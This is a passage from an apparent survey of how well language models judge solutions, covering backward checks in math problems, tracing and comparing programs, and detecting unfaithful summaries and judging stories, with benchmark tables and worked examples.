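Zhang and colleagues also report how often the first solution was right and passed its check at the first attempt. This happened on 97.8% of AddSub problems and 89.4% of GSM8K problems, but on only 30.8% of SVAMP problems and 13.8% of AQuA problems. They attribute the low figures to the difficulty of producing a flawless solution at once. But GPT-4o-mini ordinarily solves 93% of SVAMP and 81% of AQuA. If its first solutions were about that good here, the check rejected roughly two-thirds of the right answers on SVAMP and five-sixths on AQuA. (This estimate is rough, since the AddSub figure is higher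 than the model's ordinary accuracy.)

Irrelevant numbers, which SVAMP's designers added to some problems, may explain much of the trouble on that dataset. The model was told to hide one number but not to make sure that the answer depended on it. If the answer doesn't depend on the hidden number, the model can't recover it, and a pass-or-fail check leads it to reject a right answer. FOBAR was particularly useful on SVAMP. It hides every number in turn and compares candidates with each other, so a number that no candidate can recover puts none of them at a disadvantage.

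The method missed only 2.8% of wrong solutions on AQuA, but this is less impressive if it also rejected most of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues' main measure of judging also doesn't penalize rejecting right solutions. It counts a problem as a success if the solution is right or the check flags an error, so a check that rejected everything would score 100%.

### Left to themselves, models solve the problem again

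All these methods force the model to work backward. For *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted training examples of good checks, but found that existing models mostly checked an answer by solving the problem again. To get other kinds of checks, they had to tell the models to verify the answer without re-solving the problem, and then filter out invalid checks.

Qian, Su and colleagues (*SVSR*, 2026) compared re-solving a problem with proof by contradiction as ways to check answers, using a model that reads images as well as text. Re-solving gave more accurate verdicts overall, which they attribute to models' training in solving problems forward. But it was strongly biased towards accepting answers, while proof by contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. Ma and colleagues had already described the same pattern in text-only mathematics.

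Qian and colleagues give no figures for this comparison. If the solver can try again, the more balanced judge could be more useful despite its lower accuracy, because it accepts fewer wrong answers.

Because models tend to re-solve problems when they check answers, backward checks are less likely to explain why the models Lu and colleagues tested judged word problems and competition mathematics relatively well. Those models may have gained more from a second attempt at the problem, or from reading an answer that made a mistake easier to notice.

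### A different route or more computation

Checking an answer gives a model more time to work, so a fair test must compare checking with other uses of that time. Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens GPT-4o-mini used on 100 GSM8K problems. The accuracy figures below are averages over AddSub, GSM8K, SVAMP and AQuA.

| Method | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 60,000 | 90.2% |
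| Single solution and a simple verdict | 98,000 | 90.3% |
| Splitting the problem, no checks | 112,000 | 90.1% |
| Majority vote of five solutions | about 280,000 | 91.2% |
| Backward checks in every layer | 325,000 | 91.6% |
| Backward checks, skipping lower layers | 136,000 | 93.6% |

Splitting the problem used nearly as many tokens as the full method but brought no improvement, which suggests that the benefit of the backward checks did not come from extra text alone. Adding the lower layers of checking more than doubled the tokens and lowered accuracy by two points. Zhang and colleagues think the length of the text led the model to correct valid steps. False rejections would also lower accuracy, since every additional check is another chance to reject something correct.

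The full method also solves the problem again using the smaller questions and their answers, so the gains in the table could come from better verdicts or better second attempts. The cause of improvement is also unclear in a training experiment in the paper. A small Qwen model improved from 75.3% to 81.7% on 300 GSM8K problems after training on 2,700 examples with backward checks, but the experiment didn't include a comparison with training on ordinary solutions.

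Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model to check and correct its solutions, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. Training the same model on an equivalent amount of long reasoning from a stronger model raised its accuracy to 80.2%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on how they taught the model to check its work, although the stronger model's reasoning may have contained checks too.

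Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, controlled the amount of computation more carefully. Their solver was Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens for its first attempt. A second program then decided which attempts deserved another call. In that call, the model had to carry out at least two checks suited to the answer and change the answer only if a check failed. The researchers list these types of check:

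- rebuilding the equations, which can reveal a missing operation
- checking the unit and size, which can reveal hours given as minutes
- going through the stated conditions, which can reveal a forgotten discount or tax
- substituting the answer back into the problem
- solving the problem by an independent route
- comparing the chosen option with the alternatives, if the question is multiple choice

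In one comparison, the model simply continued and revised the same share of attempts, and in another it had a higher limit for a single attempt. The results are for MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens | Right answers made wrong, as a share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, up to 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
| Continuing 48% of attempts | 73.6% | 7,064 | 1.7% |
| Checking 48% of attempts | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
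| Checking every attempt | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| One attempt, up to 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | – |

With almost the same amount of compute, explicit checks scored 2.7 points higher than letting the model continue without guidance, and they changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It's unclear whether backward checks in particular helped, because the prompt also allowed the model to solve the problem by another route and the results don't separate the types of check. A longer first attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens.

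Most of the improvement came from the 45% of problems on which the first attempt ran out of tokens. Only 12% of those attempts had the right answer. Checking raised that to 49%, largely by giving the model more tokens to finish. First attempts that finished were already right 98% of the time. On GSM8K, where nearly all attempts finished, Dip and colleagues found that checking every finished solution lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%.

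## Judging a program by reading it

Code with tests is among the easiest work to check mechanically, but a language model that only reads a program has to predict what the program will do when it runs. It also has to consider inputs that nobody has listed, whereas it can check a proposed solution to an equation with one substitution.

### A function with one wrong case

This Python function should return the second-largest number in a list of two or more different numbers:

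```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    largest = second = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers[1:]:
        if n > largest:
            second = largest
            largest = n
        elif n > second:
            second = n
    return second
```

The function starts by storing the first number as both the largest and the second-largest. Given 3, 8, 5, it changes the largest to 8 and then the second-largest to 5, and correctly returns 5. Given 8, 3, 5, it changes nothing, because neither 3 nor 5 is greater than 8, and wrongly returns 8. It fails exactly when the list begins with its largest number.

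A judge that reads this function has to trace it by following the variables through one run, which is a form of state tracking. It also has to cover all inputs by making sure that no possible list breaks the function. A perfect trace of 3, 8, 5 shows no error, so the judge has to think of a list that starts with its largest number or reason about all lists at once.

For example, it could check whether `largest` and `second` always hold the two largest numbers read so far. Programmers call this kind of condition an invariant. Each pass through the loop keeps it true if it was true before, but it is false at the start, when the function has read only one number. Once someone has reported that the function fails on 8, 3, 5, tracing the code once on that input confirms the bug.

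### Following a single run

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested tracing with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines that needed no difficult arithmetic. GPT-4 predicted the output correctly 63% of the time when it answered immediately and 81% of the time with a chain of thought. One function removes any "a"s at the end of a text, then any "e"s. Given "xxxxaaee", it removes only the two "e"s, because the text still ends in "e" when the step that removes "a"s runs. GPT-4 predicted that the function would remove the "a"s as well.

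Those scores are out of date, and a model that can run code doesn't need to trace it. According to *Codoku* (2026), GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks when it worked as an agent.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test for models without tools. It used 371 programs, mostly from programming contests, each with a short input and a long one. In one case, the short input took five passes through a loop and the long one took 1,002. The models also had to give the values of several variables partway through the long run and just after the loop ended. Missing responses count as wrong in the table.

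| Model | Output, short input | Output, long input | Variables during the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93% | 77% | 66% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46% | 33% | 8% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 92% | 71% | 53% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82% | 44% | 17% | 15% |
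| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 12% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

Reasoning made a very large difference, as the third view predicts for work that involves state tracking. The short and long inputs went to the same program, so unfamiliar code can't explain why the reasoning models did worse on the long ones. But the long inputs also produced larger numbers and made the program follow different paths. Within each kind of task, Chen and colleagues found no clear sign that models made more errors on Python runs with more steps or more stored data, so the length of a run is a poor guide to how hard it is to trace.

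A model can get better at writing code without getting better at tracing it, and vice versa. WizardCoder 34B solved 73% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of writing code, compared with 54% for Code Llama 34B, the model it was built on, but it was no better than Code Llama at CRUXEval. Meta's researchers found the reverse when they trained a small model on records of Python runs. Its accuracy at predicting CRUXEval outputs rose from 45% to 74%, but after further training it fixed no more real software issues than a model trained without those records. Both results fit the familiarity view, since each model improved at what it had practised.

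Practice on such records doesn't remove every weakness. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a larger model of this kind, which correctly predicted 85% of CRUXEval outputs. Text strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of its wrong predictions.

### Tracing the program that should have been there

A judge can also misjudge a program because it knows what the program is for. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected wrong programs that met a weak standard, such as passing a tenth of the tests, and called them counterfeits. In an equal mix of counterfeits and correct programs, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% correctly, and GPT-4 about 80%. All except GPT-4 tended to accept counterfeits.

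The researchers then removed the problem descriptions and asked the models what each program would output. On inputs where a counterfeit fails, models other than GPT-4 often gave the output a correct program would produce, in some cases more often than the counterfeit's actual output.

GPT-4 occasionally did this too. The function `correct_bracketing` should have checked whether the brackets in a text match, but it began by returning "False" for any text that contained a closing bracket. When GPT-4 traced it on "()", it identified the closing bracket but concluded that the check didn't apply because an opening bracket came first, an exception the code didn't contain. In another case, GPT-4 pointed out that a program ignored capital letters but treated them as irrelevant and approved the program, although it failed one of the examples in the problem description.

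How often a model solved a problem was almost unrelated to how well it judged programs for that problem. Models were also no worse at judging their own counterfeits than other models' counterfeits, unlike in the experiments on facts and medical images. A misleading program seems to mislead most models, whichever one wrote it. (These comparisons mostly cover open models from 2023.)

To repair a program, a model must find the mistake as well as notice that there is one. When Gu, Li and colleagues told models only that a program was wrong, repairing it usually succeeded less often than writing a new one. The best result was DeepSeek-Coder's on HumanEval, where repair beat a fresh attempt on 35 of 81 problems. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had found in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* that, for many models, repair works better than a fresh attempt if they learn which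 test failed. Success in that study depended on whether the model could accurately explain what was wrong.

### Covering every input

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models could tell if two programs behave the same on every possible input. Half of the 2,400 pairs did, so guessing would give 50%. The best model, o3-mini, was right 78% of the time. Pairs that differed only in variable names were the easiest, with a top score of 92%. The top score was only 62% for CUDA programs (code that runs on graphics chips) that a compiler had rearranged to run faster.

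o3-mini rejected 91% of the CUDA program pairs that behaved differently but accepted only 28% of those that behaved the same. The programs that behaved differently came from unrelated tasks, so a judge could reject most of them just because they looked different. Li and colleagues then took a pair that o3-mini had correctly accepted and introduced a bug by deleting from one program an instruction that makes its parallel parts wait for each other. The model still called the programs equivalent. Rejecting many harmless rearrangements while missing a harmful deletion suggests that it relied heavily on appearance. With a hint about the missing instruction, it identified the bug and explained it correctly.

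Asking for a chain of thought barely helped, and it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 65% to 63%. Writing out the steps of one run of a program doesn't identify which runs matter. Models trained to reason still did best, possibly because they are better at finding those runs or at reasoning about all runs at once.

Leading models from 2024 were also weak at judging single programs. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) asked models whether each of 1,860 programs was correct, contained invalid syntax or failed in some other way. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80%, while always answering "failed in some other way" would have been right 81% of the time. On a score that gives the three verdicts equal weight, Claude did better than that constant answer, with 51 out of 100 compared with 30.

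### Judging compared with writing

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 26 models could pick the correct program from a pair written for the same contest problem, without running either. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 82% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to reason at length, did so 58% of the time, little better than guessing. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically for judging. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some models' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

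The results also allow a rough estimate of how much Gemini 2.5 Pro gains from judging its own programs. It wrote five programs per problem, and on 256 of the 1,055 problems some were right and others wrong. If someone draws two of the five programs for one of these problems, exactly one is right about 44% of the time. Gemini then picks the right one 70% to 73% of the time, depending on whether it sees its whole response or only the code, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. The improvement is therefore

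$$0.44 \times (0.70 - 0.50) \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9 points. On most other problems, all five programs were right or all five were wrong, so choosing between them could not help. Averaged over the whole set, the gain is only about 2 points.

This model judged programs correctly only slightly more often than it wrote correct code. It also had help from solving the problem itself, because the prompt told general-purpose models to write their own solution before comparing the two programs.

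Gemini judged the programs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a weaker solver, far more accurately (90%) than its own. Most other judges were also less accurate on Gemini's programs than on Claude's. The difference therefore comes largely from how subtle the mistakes are, as in the comparisons across benchmarks, and not just from Gemini judging its own work.

### Missing code and invented bugs

None of these experiments measures the gap separately for each kind of bug, but the judges' mistakes suggest where reading is weakest. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the judge missed incorrect behaviour in 37% of the wrongly accepted programs, the largest group. Some of these programs lacked a check for empty values that the description explicitly requested. Missing code is hard to spot because every line present may look fine. Judges also rejected correct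 programs because they misread a statement or faulted standard library functions whose code they couldn't see.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and that more detailed prompts can make this worse by leading them to report faults that don't exist.

Models trained to criticize code also report bugs that don't exist. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained OpenAI models to write criticism of code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and reviewers preferred their criticism to human criticism in 63% of cases where the code contained natural mistakes by a model. But the critics alone reported more imaginary bugs than contractors working with a critic, who caught about as many real ones.

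Current models catch many real bugs when reviewing a small change to a program. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, found 80% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting a change and 64% of those that people discovered only afterwards, which were presumably subtler. The reviewers could experiment in a copy of the software, so reading alone might find fewer bugs.

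The same bugs are much harder to find without a change to focus on. *PROBE* (2026) reports that ordinary coding agents found under 1% of a set of known bugs when they had to audit a whole repository (all the files in a software project). Some of their other reports may have been real bugs that the maintainers never fixed. The result still fits the search view's distinction between confirming a particular bug and looking for one anywhere.

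### Patches that depend on the rest of the software

A patch, or proposed change to existing software, may be impossible to judge from its own lines alone. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two patches to Django, a framework for building websites, that should print the last two digits of a year. One calls `format`, which is normally a built-in Python function that would work here. But the same file defines another function called `format` that expects a date instead of a number, so the patch crashes. A judge that assumed `format` was the built-in function called the two patches equivalent.

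Ugare and Chandra let judges search the repository but not run its code. They also wrote a template that required the judge to state what each patch changes, trace every relevant test and support its conclusion with evidence from the code. Spelling out the check helped, as it did with plans. On 170 difficult pairs of patches, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78% to 89% but nearly tripled the number of steps it took. The remaining mistakes often came from incomplete traces, missed assertions in the tests, or library code that the judge couldn't read.

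Claude judged 200 other patches, half of them correct, with 93% accuracy using the template and 87% without it. However, it could read the tests and a patch known to be correct, which made the task more like marking work with an answer key than deciding whether a new patch is right. The 93% therefore can't be compared with Claude's own rate of fixing such bugs.

### What running the program adds

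*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi et al., 2026) compared reading code with running it as a way to train a model that fixes software. Its judge, also called Dockerless, is given a correct patch and a proposed one. It writes a few questions about the proposed patch and uses helper agents to search the repository for answers. The judge scored a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real Python issues. GPT-5.4 reached 76% without searching the repository. On issues in several programming languages, the judge reached 72% and GPT-5.4 reached 60%.

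The researchers then trained copies of the same model, rewarding each copy's patches according to a different judge.

| Source of the reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| An earlier judge that only reads the patch | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Running the tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

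Zeng and colleagues conclude that judging a program by reading it works nearly as well as running it. The final scores are close, but the scores before training were also close to them. Dockerless produced most of the improvement that the tests did on the first two sets and none on the third, though differences this small could be chance. It also depended indirectly on running code, because its training examples came from patches that researchers had already tested.

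The main advantage of reading a patch over running it is that reading takes less preparation. Running a patch may require a separate copy of the software with the right components installed, and many private or old repositories have no usable tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) adds that tests can be brittle, but that judges that read the patch can be swayed by style.

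Running a program removes the need to trace it by hand, but checks only the inputs someone has chosen. If the tests for the second-largest function are ten random lists of five numbers, there is an 11% chance that no list begins with its largest number, in which case the tests miss the bug. With lists of 100 numbers, the chance is 90%. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found the same weakness in a standard benchmark. Stricter tests found errors in 20% of the programs by language models that had passed the benchmark's tests for medium problems, and in 40% of those that had passed for hard problems. Studies of judges usually take test results as the truth, so some of the verdicts they count as wrong may be right.

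Tests also need expected results, and a model that writes the tests may get those wrong. In *CodeJudgeBench*, most judges chose less accurately between two expected results than between two programs. *SolidCoder* (2026) avoids this problem by running the program and checking properties of the output instead of its exact value. For the second-largest function, a test could require that exactly one number in the list be greater than the result. Given 8, 3, 5, the function returns 8, and no number is greater, so the test catches the bug without anyone working out the right answer.

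A model can also trace a program itself if it has suitable inputs. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models to predict what their own programs would do, then used the predictions to choose or repair programs for contest problems. This improved the results, and using real execution instead was only slightly better. *SWE-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which combining reading with running tests helped to select better patches, since a model that reads the patches can score them differently even when they all pass the same tests.

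## Judging summaries and open-ended writing

To decide whether a summary represents its source fairly, a judge has to read both texts and compare them. No test can settle this the way running a program settles what it returns for a given input. A judge of a story has neither such a test nor a source to compare it with.

### Faithfulness and four kinds of error

Researchers call a summary faithful if its source supports everything in it. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) splits a text into separate claims and computes

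$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of claims with support}}{\text{number of claims}}.$$

In some studies, a summary with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9. Other studies count the whole summary as unfaithful if any claim is unsupported.

Studies also differ on what counts as support. If an article mentions Lyon without describing it, "Lyon, a French city" is true but goes beyond the source. The judge in *HalluScan* is allowed to use general knowledge, so it should accept this phrase. The human annotators in *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) accepted only what the source stated or implied.

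Suppose a city publishes a ten-page report on a new bus line. Page 1 shows that the line carried 4,000 passengers a day in March and 5,000 in June. Page 7 mentions that an older line on the same street, with 1,500 passengers a day, closed in April. Most of the other pages explain why the project cost too much. A summary of this report could go wrong in several ways.

| Error | Example | What the judge has to do |
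|---|---|---|
| Changed number | "The line had 6,000 passengers a day in June." | Compare the number with one sentence on page 1 |
| False inference across pages | "More people now take the bus along this street." | Add 4,000 and 1,500, and notice that the total has fallen from 5,500 to 5,000 |
| Omission | "The line went from 4,000 to 5,000 passengers a day," with no mention of the closure | Find the closure on page 7 and decide that it matters |
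| Misleading emphasis | Three sentences on the comfortable seats and half a sentence on the cost | Weigh the whole summary against the whole report |

Once the judge has found the right sentence in the source, it can catch the changed number by checking that sentence alone. The formula counts the first two errors but misses the other two, because the source supports every claim in the summaries that contain them. A summary could get a perfect score by making one trivial claim, so Tang and colleagues scored completeness separately.

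On the search view, models should judge summaries about as well as they write them. If how well they judge depends on how much work the check takes, they should catch changed numbers in a summary more reliably than omissions or false inferences.

### Solving, judging and criticising

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, compared how well the same models could write a summary, judge whether it had a flaw, and describe the flaw. They trained five models of different strength on all three tasks together, so the same knowledge was available for writing and judging. Each summary covered one aspect of a short story or article. In one example, a model wrote that a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the setting was a video game.

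The researchers measured judging as described earlier, by having the model choose the better of two answers to the same question. To measure criticism, they had the model write an objection to each answer. A person then decided which objections were valid and how serious they were, and the answer with the less serious flaw won. The researchers also tested four tasks that a program can check: adding six-digit numbers, 3-SAT, putting words in alphabetical order, and answering questions about a text.

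Answers selected by judging and by criticism were both better than an average attempt on every task, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The result for addition is hard to reconcile with the search view, which predicts no gap there. It fits the view that the gap depends on how much work checking takes, since these models answered without a chain of thought. But a judge that added the numbers again could also have produced a gain, and the models had been trained on 100,000 examples of judging for each of these tasks.

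For summaries and 3-SAT, criticism was less effective than judging. The models could often tell that a summary was poor without being able to explain what was wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a judge might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often have flaws, without finding any particular flaw. Criticism was more effective than judging for addition and the reading questions, partly because a program discarded invalid objections.

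OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that increasing model size improved models' criticism of summaries more than it improved the summaries themselves. But the largest models were still worse at criticising summaries than at judging them, by about as much as the small models were.

This study relied on people to decide which summaries were good, and they missed many flaws. Saunders and colleagues had some participants write summaries with a hidden flaw. Other participants found 27% of these flaws on their own and 45% when they could read a model's criticisms. With ordinary summaries written by a model, people found something to criticise in 54% of cases alone and in 78% with help. The share of their objections that were valid was not noticeably lower with help (71%) than without it (73%). An experiment that relies on unaided readers will therefore count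 some of a judge's correct rejections as mistakes and give it credit for overlooking the same flaws as the readers.

### Finding a small change

Starting from an already-checked summary can make labels more reliable. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT make small edits to faithful summaries of news, laws, scenes from Shakespeare and other texts. Annotators then decided whether each edit had introduced an error, and discarded unclear cases. The resulting test, SummEdits, has 6,348 edited summaries.

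GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 82.4%, and the next best model, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), reached 71.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows how accuracy varied with the type of error.

| Edit | Example | GPT-4 | Average of 13 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a name or phrase | An alliance with the Romans instead of the Volscians | 82% | 61% |
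| Using an opposite | "Abundant" data instead of "limited" data | 81% | 63% |
| Adding an unsupported fact | Staff who must delete an app "should" delete it but don't have to | 87% | 64% |
| Adding a negation | A sales call that covers insurance plans "but not" prices | 93% | 70% |

All of these are local errors, yet most of the systems were not far above chance. Part of the difficulty was knowing where to look. When GPT-4 could also see the original summary, its accuracy rose to 88.9%, close to the 90.9% that people achieved. This is the fairer comparison, because the people had read the original too. A judge with both versions can check only the few words that differ, instead of having to match every phrase with a passage in the source. GPT-4 also did better when a summary contained more kinds of error (81% for one kind and 94% for four), because it needed to find only one of them.

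A judge can reach the correct verdict without finding the error. In an earlier test by Laban and colleagues, only three of 16 models correctly explained the error in more than half of the unfaithful sentences. On a later set of edited summaries, *SummExecEdit* (2024), the best model at detecting errors was right 73% of the time, but the best combined score for detecting and explaining them was only 0.49 out of 1. GPT-4 likewise rejected invalid plans for the wrong reasons.

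When a model's judgment differs from a benchmark's label, the label is sometimes wrong. Laban and colleagues examined 101 news summaries that GPT-4 had rejected but an older benchmark had labeled faithful. In 80 of these cases, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error, at least in part.

### Errors that models make by themselves

To test how well a model judges the mistakes that models make without being told to, researchers need unedited summaries. Tang and colleagues had five models summarise specific topics from broadcast interviews and city council meetings, then hired linguists to check every sentence. GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged summaries. The table gives the judges' balanced accuracy on summaries from all five models.

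| Source and topic | GPT-3.5's summaries that were unfaithful | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, main topics | 22% | 60% | 64% |
| Interviews, minor topics | 27% | 66% | 79% |
| Council meetings, main topics | 11% | 63% | 75% |
| Council meetings, minor topics | 20% | 66% | 83% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of what GPT-3.5 could gain from self-verification. Suppose it accepts 60% of its faithful summaries of main topics in the interviews and rejects 60% of the unfaithful ones. Then 84% of the accepted summaries would be faithful, compared with 78% before filtering, a verifier gain of 6 points. It would also reject 40% of the faithful summaries. The real gain was probably smaller, because a model tends to miss more of its own mistakes than those of weaker models, and the other four models all made far more errors.

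The models summarized main topics more faithfully than minor ones, but GPT-4 had more trouble detecting the errors in main-topic summaries. Tang and colleagues trace this to information from outside the source. When an interview barely mentioned a topic, most of the models added details from their own knowledge, and judges noticed these additions relatively easily. In principle, confirming that a source doesn't support a claim requires reading all of it, but an unfamiliar name or event may stand out without a full reading.

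Other errors contain nothing unfamiliar. In one summary, three carmakers planned to cut a total of 300,000 jobs, but the figures in the source were 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000, which add up to 100,000. Another summary presented a guest's opinion about airlines as fact. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 caught fewer of these errors than small programs designed to compare a summary with its source did.

*MiniCheck* (2024) also suggests that practice in checking matters more than general ability. Its largest checker has only 770 million parameters, but it matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost. Its designers trained it on realistic errors written by GPT-4, including claims that the checker could confirm only by combining several sentences. This supports the familiarity view of judging, but it isn't evidence of a gap within one model, because the checker doesn't write summaries.

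None of these results provides much evidence about omission or misleading emphasis. The linguists in *TofuEval* labelled sentences one at a time and left out errors that arise between sentences. *C2-Faith* (2026) offers some evidence about omissions, though in chains of reasoning rather than summaries. It deleted steps from the reasoning and had three models score how complete the result was. All three gave scores that were too high. When only a few steps were missing, DeepSeek-V3.1's scores were almost unrelated to the number missing.

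### A test made of disagreements

Judges score especially low on FaithBench, a collection of 750 summaries by ten models, partly because of how its articles were selected. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), its designers chose 75 articles whose summaries had often caused existing detectors to disagree. If two detectors give opposite verdicts on every summary in a test, exactly one is right each time, so their average accuracy is 50% even if both are highly accurate on other summaries. FaithBench used more than two detectors and selected whole articles rather than individual summaries, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

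The same paper tested judges that could also see other summaries of the article, marked with the errors people had found in them. GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, reached 84.0%. Models often make similar mistakes about the same article, so the annotated summaries work somewhat like an answer key. These scores therefore don't show how well the judges would do with only the article.

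More recent judges still make a fair number of mistakes on ordinary summaries. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B's judgments differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark, and those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 29%. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short hotel descriptions, found that some judges consistently reported too many errors and others too few.

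### Why rare errors are a problem for the judge

A judge with fixed error rates becomes less useful as the summaries improve. The table assumes a judge that rejects 80% of unfaithful summaries and accepts 80% of faithful ones, which is close to GPT-4's performance on minor topics in *TofuEval*.

| Unfaithful summaries per 1,000 | Unfaithful summaries rejected | Faithful summaries rejected | Share of rejections that are correct | Verifier gain |
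|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 140 | 63% | 20 points |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 7 points |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 8% | 1.5 points |

If 20 of every 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, an editor who reviews every rejection has to read about 13 rejected summaries to find one with an error. The judge wrongly rejects a small share of the faithful summaries, but there are so many of them that these mistakes make up most of its rejections. If it wrongly rejected only 1% of the faithful summaries, or about ten, 62% of its rejections would be correct.

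Longer summaries make false rejections more common. Suppose a judge rejects a summary if it flags any sentence as unfaithful. If it wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject 41% of faithful five-sentence summaries. The table also holds the judge's error rates constant, although the errors left in better summaries may be harder to detect.

The row that applies to a current model depends heavily on what the model has to summarise. GPT-3.5's error rate varied from 11% to 27% within one study, and Laban and colleagues found errors in 17.8% of the ChatGPT summaries they considered as starting points. Newer models probably do better on the same texts. But Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported claims, has introduced a harder test meant to challenge even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Low error rates on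 short articles may therefore not carry over to complex business documents.

### When readers decide what is right

Researchers who study stories usually count a verdict as right if it agrees with readers. This limits how well any judge can do. If 80% of readers prefer the same story in every pair, a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen reader only 80% of the time.

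*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses upvotes as readers' verdicts, taken from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to the same prompt. Each of the 2,480 test pairs contains two human-written stories, one with clearly more upvotes. The researchers used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one, so its lead couldn't be due to being visible for longer. They also balanced the pairs by length, because the more popular story was longer about 65% of the time.

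| Judge | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B) | 58–60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| Best models trained on the forum's votes | 78% |
| Trained models that reason before the verdict | 72% |

The trained judges, which had between one billion and 12 billion parameters, learned from about 44,000 earlier pairs, and even some of the smallest beat Claude. This again fits the familiarity view, though the judges learned the preferences of only one forum, where the researchers noticed that surprising twists and jokes often won. Training the judges to write out their reasoning lowered their accuracy. A chain of thought helps with a plan because it records the situation after each action, but a story has no such steps to check.

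A judge may still be able to check some parts of a story step by step. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model drew up a graph of which events caused which before scoring stories. This raised the correlation between its scores and human ratings by 4% to 17% in relative terms. The survey also notes that models' ratings match people's well for ranking whole story-writing systems but only weakly to moderately for single stories. Averaging over many stories cancels out much of the error, but this doesn't help a model that has to choose between two drafts.

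Studies from 2026 disagree about how closely model judges match human readers. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model agreed with people's combined verdicts on 100 samples 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. Combining verdicts evens out individual quirks, which gives the model a slight advantage in this comparison. People agreed with each other most on the questions about quality, and on those the model's agreement with them was slightly lower than their agreement with each other.

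By contrast, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity in the study. The model systematically favoured stories written by models, although it wasn't told who wrote them. That preference changes which stories win, whereas a difference in scores alone can simply mean that one judge is more generous.

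The choice of stories may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark of paired texts that match in length and contain no grammatical or factual errors. The benchmark includes only pairs in which professional evaluators scored one text clearly above the other. Judges can't use length or errors as easy clues, which makes the test harder, but leaving out close pairs makes it easier.

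### Whether taste exceeds writing ability

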